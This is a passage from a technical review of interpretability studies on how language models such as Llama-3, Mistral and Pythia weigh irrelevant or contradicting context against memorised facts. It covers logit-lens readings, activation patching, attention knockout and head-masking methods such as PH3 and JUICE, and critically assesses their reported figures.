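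### Reading a prediction off each layer

The logit lens, which the blogger nostalgebraist introduced in 2020, applies the model's final conversion into logits at an earlier layer:

$$z^{(\ell)} = W_U \, \text{Norm}\big(x_T^{(\ell)}\big)$$

Here $x_T^{(\ell)}$ is the residual stream at the last position $T$ in layer $\ell$, Norm is the rescaling the model applies before its output step, and $W_U$ is the matrix that turns a vector into one logit per token. The result is roughly the ranking the model would give if it stopped at that layer. Cheng and colleagues took two readings per layer, one after the attention heads added their output and one after the feed-forward block.

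The analysis compares the logits of context-based candidates, query-based candidates, and words that name the class of answer, such as "languages". Llama-3 8B has 32 layers, numbered from 0 to 31. In the lower layers, the class words have higher logits than either kind of candidate. The candidates' logits begin to rise around the middle layers. The logits of the query-based candidates start to differ between context-dominant and query-dominant cases at about layer 14, and those of the context-based candidates at about layer 17. In the context-dominant cases, the context-based candidates have overtaken the query-based ones by layer 24, and the order is settled by about layer 29. In the query-dominant cases, the context-based candidates also rise but end up below the query-based ones. Mistral 7B and Pythia 6.9B show similar patterns.

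Those are averages, and the pattern for a single prompt can be much less orderly. In one published example, a sentence about the Honda Civic comes before "The original language of Tow Truck Pluck was". From layer 16, the top token is either "languages" or the fragment "/is". In layers 20 to 23, each feed-forward block puts "English" first, and the next layer's attention heads return "languages" to first place until layer 24. "English" then leads in every published reading until the feed-forward block of layer 31, the last step, puts "Japanese" first, so the answer for this prompt was not settled by layer 29.

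Cheng and colleagues conclude that the model first represents the kind of answer, then refines it into a specific answer. The early lead of the class words is weaker evidence for this than it looks. For each prompt, they compared the highest logit among a list of class words with the highest among the candidate answers. The list for places has 21 words, while a mixed case has one or two candidates from each source. The highest of 21 numbers will usually exceed the highest of two even if all are random.

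The query often contains a class word too, as in three of the five language templates ("mother tongue", "original language" and "official language"). Contextual entrainment would raise the score of such a word even if the model had formed no abstract idea of the class. Templates without a class word, like "[X] was written in", would give a cleaner test, but the published curves pool all the templates. In the Honda example, the top tokens below layer 16 were uninterpretable, so although class words such as "languages" scored above the candidates, those layers were not predicting them.

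An intervention gives better support for the proposed order. *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (2023) blocked the last position from reading parts of the query in GPT-2 and GPT-J, two older open models. Important information from the rest of the query reached the last position before information from the subject did. So information about what the query asks for seems to arrive before information about which film it concerns. In Llama, the class words' logits were also almost the same with and without the context, as expected if the class comes from the query.

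But the distinctive claim of class-based (mis)generalisation is that the class guides the choice of a feature, and the lens doesn't test that. The lens could show the same sequence if the query and the Honda sentence each just raised the scores of words associated with them. Cheng and colleagues did not run a direct test, which would remove the class information and check whether the model still answered "Japanese". The closest evidence comes from Kukreja and colleagues, who found that some individual heads attend strongly to words of the expected type even in a sentence about a different relation.

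### The same reading in other model families

Fouilhé and colleagues applied the logit lens to all 31 of their models, using contexts that contradicted the memorised capital. The prompt either asserted or denied the false capital, with or without 128 tokens of unrelated prose before the question. For each of these four conditions, they ran 500 prompts and averaged the logit gap between the first tokens of the two answers at every layer. In every family, the two answers separated clearly only in the second half of the network. Llama-3 8B fits this pattern, since the competition in layers 17 to 24 begins just past the middle. The timing therefore looks similar for contradicting and irrelevant context, and for models with and without assistant training.

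Fouilhé and colleagues averaged over prompts without separating those where the context determined the answer from those where it did not. A gap near zero in the lower layers could therefore mean that neither answer leads on any prompt, or that leads in opposite directions cancel out. Cheng and colleagues published separate curves for the two outcomes, and these differ starting at about layer 14.

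A model's eventual answer may also become readable late when the prompt contains no competing answer. *A Comparative Analysis of LLM Memorization at Statistical and Internal Levels* (2026) used the lens on text that models had memorised and text that they hadn't. For both, the probability of the next token rose gradually in the early layers and sharply in the later ones, although memorised tokens reached much higher probabilities.

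An answer can also influence the computation before the lens can detect it. In *Understanding the Dynamics of Demonstration Conflict in In-Context Learning*, Jiao, Wang and Hu (2026) gave Qwen3 and Llama 3 models several worked examples, all but one of which followed the same rule. They trained linear probes, simple classifiers that try to identify a rule from a layer's internal vectors, and these detected both rules, most prominently in the early and middle layers. The lens gave both rules almost no probability until the late layers, where both rose together. In the latest layer shown, the correct rule had a probability of 39% and the rule from the odd example had 22%.

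This task has no memorised answer, so it is only analogous to the capitals experiment. Jiao and colleagues also point out that a probe can detect information the model never uses. Still, their result is a good reason not to assume that the layer where two curves diverge is the one that determines the answer. Earlier layers may already contain the information for both answers in a form that the output matrix can't convert into words.

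### Damaging the input and restoring one state

Activation patching requires three kinds of run. In the clean run, the model processes the prompt normally and the researchers store the vector at every position and layer. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the vectors for chosen words before the first layer. In the restoration run, they add the same noise but replace one vector with its stored clean version, then let the model continue from there. They repeat this for every position and layer. If an answer recovers, the restored vector must carry something the answer depends on.

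Cheng and colleagues added noise either to the subject and object of the context ("Honda Civic" and "Honda") or to the subject of the query ("A Secret"). The noise had a standard deviation of about 0.3, three times that of the vectors it was added to. The restoration effect for an answer $t$, with the state at position $i$ and layer $\ell$ restored, is

$$RE(i,\ell,t) = \log P(t \mid \text{noise, state } (i,\ell) \text{ restored}) - \log P(t \mid \text{noise})$$

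They then compared the effect on the two candidates. When the noise was on the context, they computed

$$\Delta_{\text{context}}(i,\ell) = RE(i,\ell,C_{\text{cand}}) - RE(i,\ell,Q_{\text{cand}})$$

and when it was on the query's subject, they reversed the subtraction to get $\Delta_{\text{query}}$. In an invented example, noise on the Honda sentence leaves "Japanese" at 5% and "French" at 60%. Restoring one vector moves them to 20% and 50%. With natural logarithms, the restoration effect is 1.39 for "Japanese" and −0.18 for "French", so $\Delta_{\text{context}}$ is 1.57. The softmax sums cancel in this subtraction, so the measure equals the movement in the logit gap between the two answers.

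In Llama-3 8B, information from the context's subject and object reaches the last position from layer 17 onwards, and its effect grows after layer 24. Information from the query's subject arrives earlier, from layer 8, and its effect grows after layer 16. Cheng and colleagues describe these as two circuits, one for the context and one for the query, and find both in context-dominant and query-dominant cases. They also find the query circuit when no context is present. The circuits differ in strength, which they summarise by the largest value of $\Delta$ at any position and layer.

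| Kind of case | Largest effect, context pathway | Largest effect, query pathway |
|---|---|---|
| Context-dominant | 2.28 | 1.10 |
| Query-dominant | 1.25 | 1.37 |

In context-dominant cases, the best single restoration in the context multiplies the odds of the context-based candidate against its rival by almost 10, assuming natural logarithms. The best restoration in the query multiplies the rival's odds against the context-based candidate by only 3. This difference fits the idea that the stronger pathway determines the answer.

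In query-dominant cases, the largest query effect exceeds the largest context effect by only 0.12, or a factor of 3.9 against 3.5. Each figure is the maximum from a large grid of averages, and Cheng and colleagues don't estimate how much it would vary with another sample of prompts. The evidence that the two kinds of case differ is stronger than the evidence that the query pathway has the larger effect in query-dominant cases. Most of the difference between the two kinds is in the largest context effect, which falls from 2.28 in context-dominant cases to 1.25 in query-dominant ones, while the largest query effect rises only from 1.10 to 1.37.

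The two columns are also probably not on the same scale. The noise affects two names in the context but only one in the query, and it leaves the words "The original language of" intact, so the measurement misses any support for "French" that comes from those words. Before any intervention in the knockout experiment, the query-based candidates in Llama's query-dominant cases had an average probability of 35.2%, compared with 6.6% for the context-based ones. A margin of 0.12 is far too small to account for that difference.

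Either source can affect the answer only if attention heads carry something from it to the last position, so two pathways were already expected. Patching adds information about when each pathway acts and how strong it is relative to the other. It locates these effects by position and layer but doesn't identify the components involved, so the term "circuit" is stronger than the evidence supports.

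In five models, Kukreja and colleagues studied a related early step, where feed-forward blocks at the subject's position add associated information, such as attributes of Germany at the word "Germany". An irrelevant sentence left this signal effectively unchanged. Cancelling the early feed-forward outputs at the subject lowered the correct answer's logit by 3.1 to 5.5 points for a query alone and by 3.1 to 4.6 after a short irrelevant fact. The blocks also added associated information at the words of the irrelevant context. In the Honda prompt, this would make information about Japan available to later heads, while the information about "A Secret" stayed in place.

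### Blocking what the last position can read

Attention knockout tests whether a model relies on a route between tokens by blocking attention along it. Each attention head scores the positions it can read, and softmax turns those scores into weights that add up to one. Setting a token's score to minus infinity makes its weight zero, so the head takes no information from that token. *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations* did this over windows of nine neighbouring layers in GPT-2 and five in GPT-J. Cheng and colleagues blocked only two separate layers per model, at the last position.

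A knockout also changes what the heads take from the remaining tokens, because their weights must still add up to one. Let $P_h$ be the contribution of the blocked tokens to the output of head $h$, $U_h$ the contribution of all the others, and $a_h$ the share of attention that the blocked tokens had. Kukreja and colleagues show that, if nothing else about the head's input changes,

$$\text{output}_{\text{blocked}} - \text{output}_{\text{original}} = -P_h + \frac{a_h}{1-a_h}\,U_h$$

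If half of a head's attention is on the context, blocking the context doubles the query's contribution to the head's output. A rise in "French" after a knockout can therefore come from removing the Honda sentence, from the query's larger contribution, or from both.

For each model, Cheng and colleagues chose the layer where attention first writes context information into the last position and the layer where it writes the most. At these layers, they let the last position attend only to the query in context-dominant cases and only to the context in query-dominant cases. They counted how many answers changed to a candidate from the other source. The table also shows the answers that belonged to neither source, recomputed from the published counts.

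| Model and blocked layers | Context-dominant: flipped | Stayed context-based | Neither | Query-dominant: flipped | Stayed query-based | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 8B (17, 24) | 465 | 407 | 128 | 225 | 704 | 71 |
| Mistral 7B (18, 24) | 437 | 514 | 49 | 232 | 713 | 55 |
| Pythia 6.9B (19, 24) | 470 | 486 | 44 | 294 | 648 | 58 |

Changing two layers out of 32 flips nearly half of the context-dominant answers. Cheng and colleagues take this to confirm that the two sources compete and that these layers are key to promoting the context-based candidate. They also argue that the intervention preserves the model's abilities, because about 950 of every 1,000 answers are still candidates from one source or the other. That figure is roughly right for most of the table, but it is only 872 for Llama's context-dominant cases.

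### What the control layers show

Blocking any two layers might disturb an answer, so the causal claim needs a comparison with layers chosen at random. Cheng and colleagues ran the same intervention on two random layers below the chosen pair and on two above it, averaging three runs of each. They published only the candidates' average probabilities for these controls, not the number of flips, so readers can't tell how many of Llama's 465 flips would also have occurred with a random pair.

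The next table gives the probabilities in percent before the intervention, followed by the changes in percentage points.

| Cases | Candidate | Before | Chosen layers | Two lower layers | Two higher layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, context-dominant | Context-based | 25.5 | −12.4 | −4.6 | −4.4 |
| | Query-based | 8.6 | +6.2 | +0.3 | +4.0 |
| Llama, query-dominant | Query-based | 35.2 | −8.4 | −9.5 | −1.8 |
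| | Context-based | 6.6 | +4.7 | +1.1 | +0.5 |
| Mistral, context-dominant | Context-based | 22.6 | −8.0 | −2.7 | −3.6 |
| | Query-based | 8.2 | +4.2 | 0.0 | +1.0 |
| Mistral, query-dominant | Query-based | 33.0 | −8.0 | −7.5 | −1.3 |
| | Context-based | 6.5 | +4.2 | +1.2 | −0.1 |
| Pythia, context-dominant | Context-based | 22.3 | −8.7 | −4.0 | −1.8 |
| | Query-based | 7.4 | +4.1 | +1.0 | +0.4 |
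| Pythia, query-dominant | Query-based | 26.6 | −5.8 | −6.1 | −1.0 |
| | Context-based | 6.3 | +3.3 | +0.6 | −0.1 |

The context-dominant cases support the claim fairly well. In all three models, blocking the chosen layers lowered the context-based candidate at least twice as much as blocking either control pair, and raised the query-based candidate more. Llama's higher layers are a partial exception, because blocking them raised the query-based candidate by 4.0 points, nearly two thirds of the rise from blocking the chosen pair. The context must still have some influence in those layers.

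In the query-dominant cases, by contrast, blocking two lower layers in Llama cut the query-based answer by 9.5 points, more than the 8.4 points from blocking the chosen layers. The lower layers also had the larger effect in Pythia, and the two effects were almost equal in Mistral. The fall in the query-based answer is therefore not specific to the chosen layers, but the rise in the context-based answer is. In Llama, that rise was 4.7 points when the chosen layers were blocked, compared with 1.1 for the lower layers. The main results table in *Stochastic Chameleons* doesn't show the effect of the lower layers separately, because it averages the lower and higher controls into a single fall of 5.7 points.

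The patching results suggest why the lower layers matter so much here. Information from the query's subject begins to reach the last position at layer 8, and the lower controls were random pairs from the layers below 17, so some of them would have cut off the query's information as it was arriving. *Paths Not Taken* (2025), a study of factual recall in several languages, used knockout over sliding windows and found that subject and relation information reaches the last position in layers 10 to 20. Layer numbers don't carry over exactly between models, but this range overlaps with both the lower controls and the chosen layers. The lower layers are therefore a poor control for the query pathway, though they are a reasonable one for the context pathway.

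The choice of layers favours the same conclusion. Cheng and colleagues picked both layers because the context's contribution peaks there, apparently using the same prompts as in the knockout. They did not pick a matching pair for the query. Layers chosen this way should affect the context-based candidate more than random layers would. A test on new prompts would show how well the choice generalises.

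The intervention may also have blocked more than the context. In the context-dominant cases, the last position could attend only to query tokens, which implies that the special token at the start of the prompt was blocked too. Kukreja and colleagues found heads that put part of their attention on that token when a query stands alone. Blocking it would make those heads attend more to the query than they do without any context, which could inflate the number of flips.

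### Answers that do not flip

By definition, deleting the context from the prompt would change every context-dominant answer. The knockout accounts for only part of the context's effect. In Llama, 407 of the 1,000 answers stayed context-based after the knockout, and in Mistral and Pythia about half did.

Some of the context's influence must come through layers that remained open. For instance, the last position could still attend to the Honda sentence in layers 18 to 23, which lie inside the range where the lens shows the two candidates competing. The method also left indirect routes open at every layer. The query's tokens come after the context and can attend to it, so information about Honda may reach "language" or "A Secret" first, and the last position can then pick it up from those tokens without attending to the Honda sentence.

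*Summing Up the Facts* (2024) found this kind of spread within queries, where some information about the subject had already moved to the words that express the relation. When the researchers blocked attention from those words to the subject, the correct answer ranked lower in what certain heads extracted from those words. The experiment did not involve irrelevant context, but information from such context could spread through the same attention mechanism.

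Kukreja and colleagues tested how much of the irrelevant context's effect on the last position comes from attention heads reading it directly. At that position, they replaced the output of the heads in the middle third of the layers with what the same heads produce for the query alone. In Llama, Mistral, Pythia and GPT-2 XL, this recovered between 41% and 90% of the logit the correct answer had lost. Blocking the same heads from reading the context directly raised the correct answer's logit by at most 0.17. The change in the heads' output therefore came mostly from something other than direct reading of the irrelevant text at that position. Qwen2.5-7B was an exception, with no clear recovery after a long irrelevant paragraph.

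They also restored the output of attention and feed-forward blocks together, one third of the network at a time. Excluding Qwen again, restoring the early third recovered almost nothing (−3% to 12%), the middle third 56% to 74%, and the late third 69% to 115%. Recovery rises with depth partly because of the method, since the late layers' output for the query alone already contains the answer. But the weak result for the early third fits the evidence that irrelevant context does little harm at first. These experiments measure how much support a correct answer loses, often with no competing answer in the context, so their percentages can't be applied directly to the 407 unflipped answers. They show how much a context can change an answer even when the last position barely attends to it.

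The query-dominant answers flipped even less often, and timing probably explains much of this. By layer 17, information about Malaysia has been reaching the last position for several layers. Blocking the query at that point stops new information from arriving but doesn't remove what the residual stream already holds. Information from the context only starts to arrive around layer 17, so a knockout there blocks much more of it.

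The query-based answers also started with larger leads over their rivals. In Llama's query-dominant cases, the winning candidate was on average five times as probable as its rival, compared with three times in the context-dominant cases. Pythia's query-based candidates had the smallest lead of the three models, at about four times the probability of their rivals, and its query-dominant answers flipped most often. Even with the query blocked at both layers, the query-based candidates stayed well ahead on average in all three models. In Llama, their average probability was 26.8%, compared with 11.3% for their rivals.

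## Switching off the attention heads that carry context

Blocking attention from the last position to the context at two chosen layers left about half of the context-dominant answers unchanged. Each layer of Llama-3.1-8B has 32 attention heads, and only a few of them may carry most of what the context contributes. Several groups have searched for such heads and switched them off, but they found different sets and disagree about whether a head has a fixed role.

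### Heads that raise the score of context words

Niu and colleagues searched the 1,024 heads of Llama-3.1-8B for those behind contextual entrainment. Testing heads one at a time could miss heads that work together, so they gave every head $h_j$ a switch $m_j$, equal to 1 for on and 0 for off, and trained all the switches at once. The heads of a layer then add this to the residual stream:

$$\sum_j m_j\, h_j(x)$$

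Gradient descent can't adjust a plain on/off switch, because a small change in its setting usually has no effect. Niu and colleagues therefore gave each head an adjustable number, added random noise to it and squeezed the result into the range from 0 to 1. The model used the rounded value, while the training signal passed through the unrounded one. The training minimised a loss with two parts:

$$\mathcal{L} = \left(z_{\text{distractor}} - z_{\text{correct}}\right) + \lambda\,\frac{1}{|H|}\sum_j p_j$$

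Here $z_{\text{distractor}}$ is the logit of the competing word, $z_{\text{correct}}$ is the logit of the right answer, $|H|$ is the number of heads, and $p_j$ is the probability that head $j$ is off. The loss falls as the right answer's logit increases relative to the competing word's, and rises as more heads are switched off. In the published formula, the last term contains the probability that a head stays on, which would reward switching off as many heads as possible. The version above uses the probability that a head is off, to match the paper's stated aim of finding as few heads as possible to switch off.

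For country capitals, the search chose 36 heads, or 3.5% of the total. The table gives averages over the test prompts for this relation.

| | All heads on, no context | All heads on, with context | 36 heads off, no context | 36 heads off, with context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit of the correct capital | 19.51 | 20.68 | 19.49 | 21.21 |
| Logit of the distracting capital | 8.75 | 12.99 | 7.87 | 8.01 |
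| Average rank of the distracting capital | 1,756.7 | 37.5 | 1,707.3 | 1,289.6 |

The context normally raised the distracting capital's logit by 4.24, but by only 0.14 with the 36 heads switched off. In the prompt that falsely places Germany's capital in Moscow and then asks about Nigeria, "Moscow" dropped from fourth place to 68th and "Berlin" from second to 53rd. At least in this case, the heads seem to carry associations such as "Berlin" as well as words repeated from the context.

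The correct capital had an average rank of 1.00 in all four conditions, so switching off the heads only made an answer that already ranked below it less likely. It did not reverse any context-dominant outcomes. The Honda case is harder because "Japanese" ranks first and would have to drop below another answer.

Switching off the capital heads mostly did little harm to the model's other abilities. Accuracy on spelling correction and translation fell by up to about 3 percentage points, and accuracy on two-digit addition did not fall. For factual recall without context, Niu and colleagues report how often the right answer was in the model's top three and top ten. The top-three figures for the altered model look unreliable, because they equal its top-ten figures in all 15 relations. Top-ten accuracy changed by a few points at most for most relations, but it fell from 97% to 83% for the continents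 of landmarks. The altered model ranked the right country first for 54.5% of landmarks, down from 72%, though Niu and colleagues consider first-place accuracy too unstable to rely on.

### Heads whose support for the answer weakens

Entrainment heads were chosen for their effect on the gap between two answers. Kukreja and colleagues wanted to know why irrelevant context also lowers the correct answer's own logit. They looked for heads that attend to the context and support the correct answer less when it is present. Their intrusion score for head $h$ is

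$$s_{\text{int}}(h) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} a_h^{(i)} \max\!\left(0,\; D_h^{(i)}(Q) - D_h^{(i)}(C+Q)\right)$$

where $N$ is the number of prompts, $a_h$ is the share of the head's attention that goes from the last position to the context, and $D_h$ is the head's direct contribution to the correct answer's logit. If a head gives the context 40% of its attention and its contribution falls from 0.5 to 0.2, that prompt scores 0.12. A head that ignores the context scores 0, and so does one whose support rises. Kukreja and colleagues call the highest-scoring heads intrusion heads.

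High-scoring heads necessarily give the correct answer less support, but the score doesn't show where the loss comes from. For twenty high-scoring heads per model, Kukreja and colleagues divided each head's output according to the tokens that supplied it. They first excluded the heads that help most when the context contains the answer. The table shows how a short irrelevant fact changed the heads' combined support for the correct answer, measured on facts not used to choose the heads. It omits the start token, whose contribution barely changed.

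| Model | Total change | From the context | From the query's subject | From the query's relation words | From the last position |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.06 | 0.00 | +0.04 | −0.03 | −0.07 |
| Mistral-7B | −0.07 | −0.01 | +0.02 | +0.05 | −0.12 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −0.25 | +0.07 | −0.06 | +0.05 | −0.33 |
| Pythia-6.9B | −0.66 | 0.00 | −0.28 | −0.23 | −0.15 |
| GPT-2 XL | −2.95 | −0.04 | −1.08 | −1.41 | −0.37 |

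The heads take less support for the correct answer from the query. The context itself contributes almost nothing against that answer, so "Computers are useful" does not directly reduce support for "Berlin", at least through these heads. The heads also add support for words in the context, such as "Computers", although the score used to select the heads didn't measure this effect.

The description "from the query" fits Pythia and GPT-2 XL best. In Llama, Mistral and Qwen, most of the loss comes from the last position, whose vector may already contain information from the context by the time these heads read it. The totals also aren't shares of the fall in the correct answer's final logit. In GPT-2 XL, the twenty heads lost 2.95 while that logit fell by only 0.38, so other components must have offset much of the loss. In Llama, the heads lost 0.06 while the logit fell by 1.45.

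Any text before the query may weaken these heads' support for the correct answer to some extent, whatever the text is about. When Kukreja and colleagues used neutral filler of the same length as a baseline, much of the difference in support disappeared, although the heads still favoured words from the irrelevant sentence.

Kukreja and colleagues confirmed that the heads matter by intervening on the twenty highest-scoring ones, without the exclusion. They replaced these heads' outputs at the last position with their outputs from the query alone. After a short irrelevant fact, this restored 24% of the logit the correct answer had lost in Llama, 18% in Mistral, 58% in Pythia and 93% in GPT-2 XL. Doing the same with twenty random heads restored less than 5% in each of these models. Qwen has no comparable figure because a short irrelevant fact raised the correct answer's logit.

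None of Llama's twenty highest-scoring intrusion heads is among the 36 entrainment heads for capitals. Kukreja and colleagues take this as evidence that the two searches found different heads. But twenty heads drawn at random from 1,024 would include only 0.7 of the 36 on average, and none about half the time. Among the 150 highest-scoring intrusion heads, seven are entrainment heads, against about five expected by chance. The two sets therefore look unrelated, but the overlap doesn't show that they exclude each other. Their positions are better evidence of a difference, since 17 of the twenty intrusion heads are in the last third of the network, compared with three of the 36 entrainment heads.

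### Why this is more than a contest

The intrusion results suggest that the context supports "Japanese" and also changes how much support the query provides for "French". The two pathways that Cheng and colleagues describe suggest a simpler process, in which the model gives whichever answer has more support, and cutting off the context should leave the query's support intact.

The earlier tests on the middle third of the layers support the same conclusion. In four of the five models, restoring the heads' outputs from a run without context recovered much of the lost logit, but blocking the heads from reading the context directly did not. The context has probably already altered the vectors that these heads read.

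The comparison is slightly uneven, because outputs from a clean run add support for the right answer regardless of how the original support was lost. They also overwrite useful information. When the context stated the correct answer, restoring the same outputs removed 33% to 87% of that context's benefit, depending on the model.

Both processes could occur in the Honda case. "Japanese" might gain support from the Honda sentence while "French" loses support it would normally get from "A Secret". Kukreja and colleagues chose contexts without a rival answer, so they did not test both processes together. A direct test would apply their division by source to both answers in context-dominant and query-dominant prompts.

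### Masking ten heads on four tasks

A practical remedy can't rely on a clean run, because someone who had the prompt without the irrelevant text could use that prompt instead. Kukreja and colleagues therefore blocked about ten intrusion heads per model (roughly 1% of all heads) from reading the context at the last position. They chose the heads once, using factual recall, and excluded any that scored highly for retrieving answers from helpful context.

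They then tested this mask on four tasks, using up to four base models of about 7 to 8 billion parameters. GSM-IC adds an irrelevant sentence to a school math problem, and GSM-DC adds irrelevant steps to the structure of such problems. HotpotQA asks questions whose answers require two passages, and PubMedQA asks biomedical questions about an abstract. For HotpotQA and PubMedQA, they kept the supporting text and added unrelated passages or abstracts. The table shows how much of the lost accuracy each intervention recovered.

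| Task | About ten heads masked | Twenty heads masked, including retrieval heads | Clean state copied in |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM-DC | 57.3% | 28.8% | 96.7% |
| GSM-IC | 58.5% | 27.8% | 108.8% |
| HotpotQA | 48.5% | 29.5% | 85.5% |
| PubMedQA | 63.3% | 35.9% | 99.3% |
| Mean | 56.9% | 30.5% | 97.6% |

Masking twenty heads recovered less accuracy than masking ten, presumably because some of the additional heads also help the model use relevant passages. The ten-head mask helped substantially when there were many distracting passages. Eight of them lowered Llama's accuracy on HotpotQA from 68% to 18%, and the mask raised it to 47%. With four, however, the mask left Llama's accuracy at 44% and lowered Qwen's from 50% to 46%.

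The 57% average is also uncertain. An appendix that compares the interventions on the same set of conditions gives 45.3% for PubMedQA instead of 63.3%, which would lower the average to about 52%. The GSM-IC figure comes from only two models, Mistral (46% recovery) and Llama (71%).

In Llama, the ten-head mask barely helped with factual recall, even though that task was used to identify the heads. It raised the correct answer's logit by only 0.009 after a short irrelevant fact and 0.015 after a long paragraph, although the context had lowered it by 1.45 and 1.88. That is less than 1% of the lost logit, whereas the mask recovers about half of the lost accuracy on other tasks. Answering from a passage may depend more on these heads than recalling a fact does, but the experiments don't explain the difference. The 57% figure therefore can't be used to estimate how many context-dominant answers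 the mask would reverse in prompts like the Honda one.

The 97.6% in the last column comes from what Kukreja and colleagues call an oracle repair. At each step of generating the answer, they replaced the vector at the last position with the one from a clean run, without the irrelevant text. In Llama, Mistral and Pythia, they did this at layer 30 of 32, when the model has nearly finished computing its next token. The clean vector probably already contains most of the clean answer by then, so copying it in should restore accuracy almost regardless of where the interference started. The repair therefore shows how much accuracy could be recovered in principle, but gives little evidence of where the interference starts.

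### Memory heads and context heads

These searches found sets of heads that appear to have particular functions. Researchers disagree about whether those functions stay the same across prompts, mainly prompts whose context contradicts the memorised answer.

Jin, Cao and colleagues (2024) first argued that heads have fixed roles, in *Cutting Off the Head Ends the Conflict*. They put sentences such as "The capital of France is Rome" before a question about the capital, using only questions that the model answered correctly without the sentence. For each head in GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, they compared how sensitive the predictions of the memorised and false answers were to that head's output. They called the top 5% of heads for the memorised answer memory heads and the top 5% for the false answer context heads. When they converted each head's output directly into a predicted token, the memory heads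 more often produced the memorised capital, and the context heads more often produced the false one.

Their method for controlling the conflict, called PH3, uses path patching to measure a head's direct effect:

1. Run the original prompt and store every head's output.
2. Replace the false capital with a placeholder, run the prompt again and store the outputs.
3. Run the original prompt once more with every head fixed at its original output, except for one head that gets its output from the placeholder run.
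4. Measure how much the gap between the false and memorised answers changes.

PH3 then sets to zero the outputs of the heads that most oppose the desired answer. Across eight models, removing context heads raised the average share of memorised answers from 49.7% to 93.7%, and removing memory heads raised the share of answers from the context from 50.3% to 88.8%. Heads chosen using prompts about capitals also worked for official languages, countries and continents. In LLaMA2-7B, the share of memorised answers about official languages rose from 18.8% to 73.7%. Jin and colleagues conclude that the method finds "universal" memory and context heads. But all four relations concern geography, and the gain was sometimes modest. In GPT-2 XL, the share of memorised answers about countries rose from 37.2% to 50.9%.

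### Different heads for different relations

Niu and colleagues argue that fixed roles for heads can't explain their results, because their search found a different set of entrainment heads for each of 15 relations. The sets ranged from 30 heads for countries' languages to 110 for products and the companies that make them. Niu and colleagues also object that Jin and colleagues tested heads in isolation and ignored how they interact.

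Finding different sets of heads for different relations is good evidence of relation-specific roles only if repeated searches on one relation give similar sets. Niu and colleagues repeated the search for capitals five times and found between 60 and 96 heads, compared with 36 originally. They measured the overlap between two runs as the number of heads found by both divided by the number found by at least one. The overlap ranged from 0.32 to 0.55, well above the 0.03 to 0.05 expected by chance but far from 1. Some of the variation between relations could therefore come from the search itself, so the test for relation-specific roles is whether two searches on different relations overlap less than two searches on the same one.

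Switching off the capital heads also widened the gap between the correct and distracting answers in all 14 other relations. For countries' largest cities, the gap grew from 8.68 to 13.27 logits, almost the same as when switching off the heads found for that relation (13.35). For company headquarters, it grew from 3.94 to only 6.81, compared with 14.68 for that relation's own heads. These results suggest that the relations share a core set of heads, while other heads matter more for particular relations.

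Intrusion heads appear much more stable across tasks. Kukreja and colleagues repeated the search on each of the four tasks and on a test where the model must identify who received an object. In every model, at least nine of the ten heads matched those found with factual recall. This is surprising because resampling the facts within factual recall changed the twenty highest-scoring heads considerably (overlap of 0.49 to 0.67). A top ten may be more stable than a top twenty. Intrusion and entrainment heads are also found using different scores, so one type could be general while the other depends on the relation.

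### Heads that change role

Li, Chen and Tong (2025), in *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models*, also challenge the idea that heads have fixed roles, but they keep the relation the same and change the kind of conflict. They gave Gemma-2b, a small open Google model, questions about capitals preceded by either one false sentence or a coherent false passage, and removed heads one at a time. The table covers the four heads whose removal most increased the probability of the false answer after a single false sentence.

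| Head (layer, number) | False answer: after one sentence | False answer: after a passage | Memorised answer: after one sentence | Memorised answer: after a passage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8, 0 | +0.18 | +0.04 | −0.03 | −0.03 |
| 15, 6 | +0.16 | +0.08 | −0.04 | −0.04 |
| 9, 3 | +0.13 | −0.17 | −0.08 | +0.09 |
| 13, 5 | +0.11 | −0.13 | −0.03 | +0.07 |

After a single false sentence, all four act as memory heads, because removing them helps the false answer. After a passage, two of them act as context heads. (One copy of the paper calls all four "context heads", but the conference version of Li and colleagues calls them memory heads, which fits the numbers.) Heads picked for a large effect in one condition often show a smaller effect in another by chance, but chance wouldn't readily explain effects this large in the opposite direction. The evidence is limited to two heads in one small model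 on one relation.

Li and colleagues also removed whole layers, or just their attention or feed-forward parts. Removing almost any of these lowered the probability of the memorised answer in prompts without a false statement and raised it in prompts with one. This is weaker evidence of changing roles, because a probability near 1 can hardly rise and one near 0 can hardly fall, so almost any damage to the model could produce this pattern.

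Removing several heads together did not always help more than removing fewer, even when removing each one alone had helped. After a false passage, the memorised answer had a probability of 0.03. Removing the best head raised it to 0.12, and removing the best three raised it to 0.24, but removing the best ten raised it only to 0.14. Li and colleagues suggest that removing earlier heads changes the input to later ones, so a later head may no longer do what it did when tested alone.

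They illustrate this with a mathematical model that has two layers and one head per layer. It learns to recall facts and to copy the word that followed an earlier occurrence of the current one. The second head performs both tasks. When a prompt calls for both at once, the model gives the memorised answer if

$$e^{C_1} C_3 < e^{C_2} C_4$$

and copies from the context otherwise. $C_1$ and $C_2$ determine how strongly the head attends to the word to copy and to the subject of the fact, while $C_3$ and $C_4$ set how strongly it then supports each answer. The first head supplies the information needed for copying. Removing it leaves the second head to recall the fact, but a method that had already labelled both as context heads would remove the second one too and lose the answer.

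The remedy, JUICE (short for "Just Run Twice"), first selects a few heads, typically five, whose outputs can be scaled up or down to favour the desired answer under every type of conflict. It then runs the model on the prompt and records those heads' outputs. On a second run, it adds scaled copies of the recorded outputs, so each adjustment uses the head's output before any other change. The table shows accuracy averaged over six relations when the aim was to recover the memorised fact. The single-run version omits the recording step.

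| Method | Gemma-2b: no false text | Gemma-2b: false sentence | Gemma-2b: false passage | LLaMA2-7B: no false text | LLaMA2-7B: false sentence | LLaMA2-7B: false passage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered model | 78.1% | 11.3% | 0.2% | 82.5% | 25.9% | 0.2% |
| PH3 | 61.2% | 41.1% | 42.4% | 80.6% | 82.0% | 54.5% |
| Single-run version | 76.7% | 59.4% | 52.7% | 80.2% | 74.4% | 71.1% |
| JUICE | 79.1% | 75.3% | 73.4% | 82.2% | 82.5% | 83.0% |

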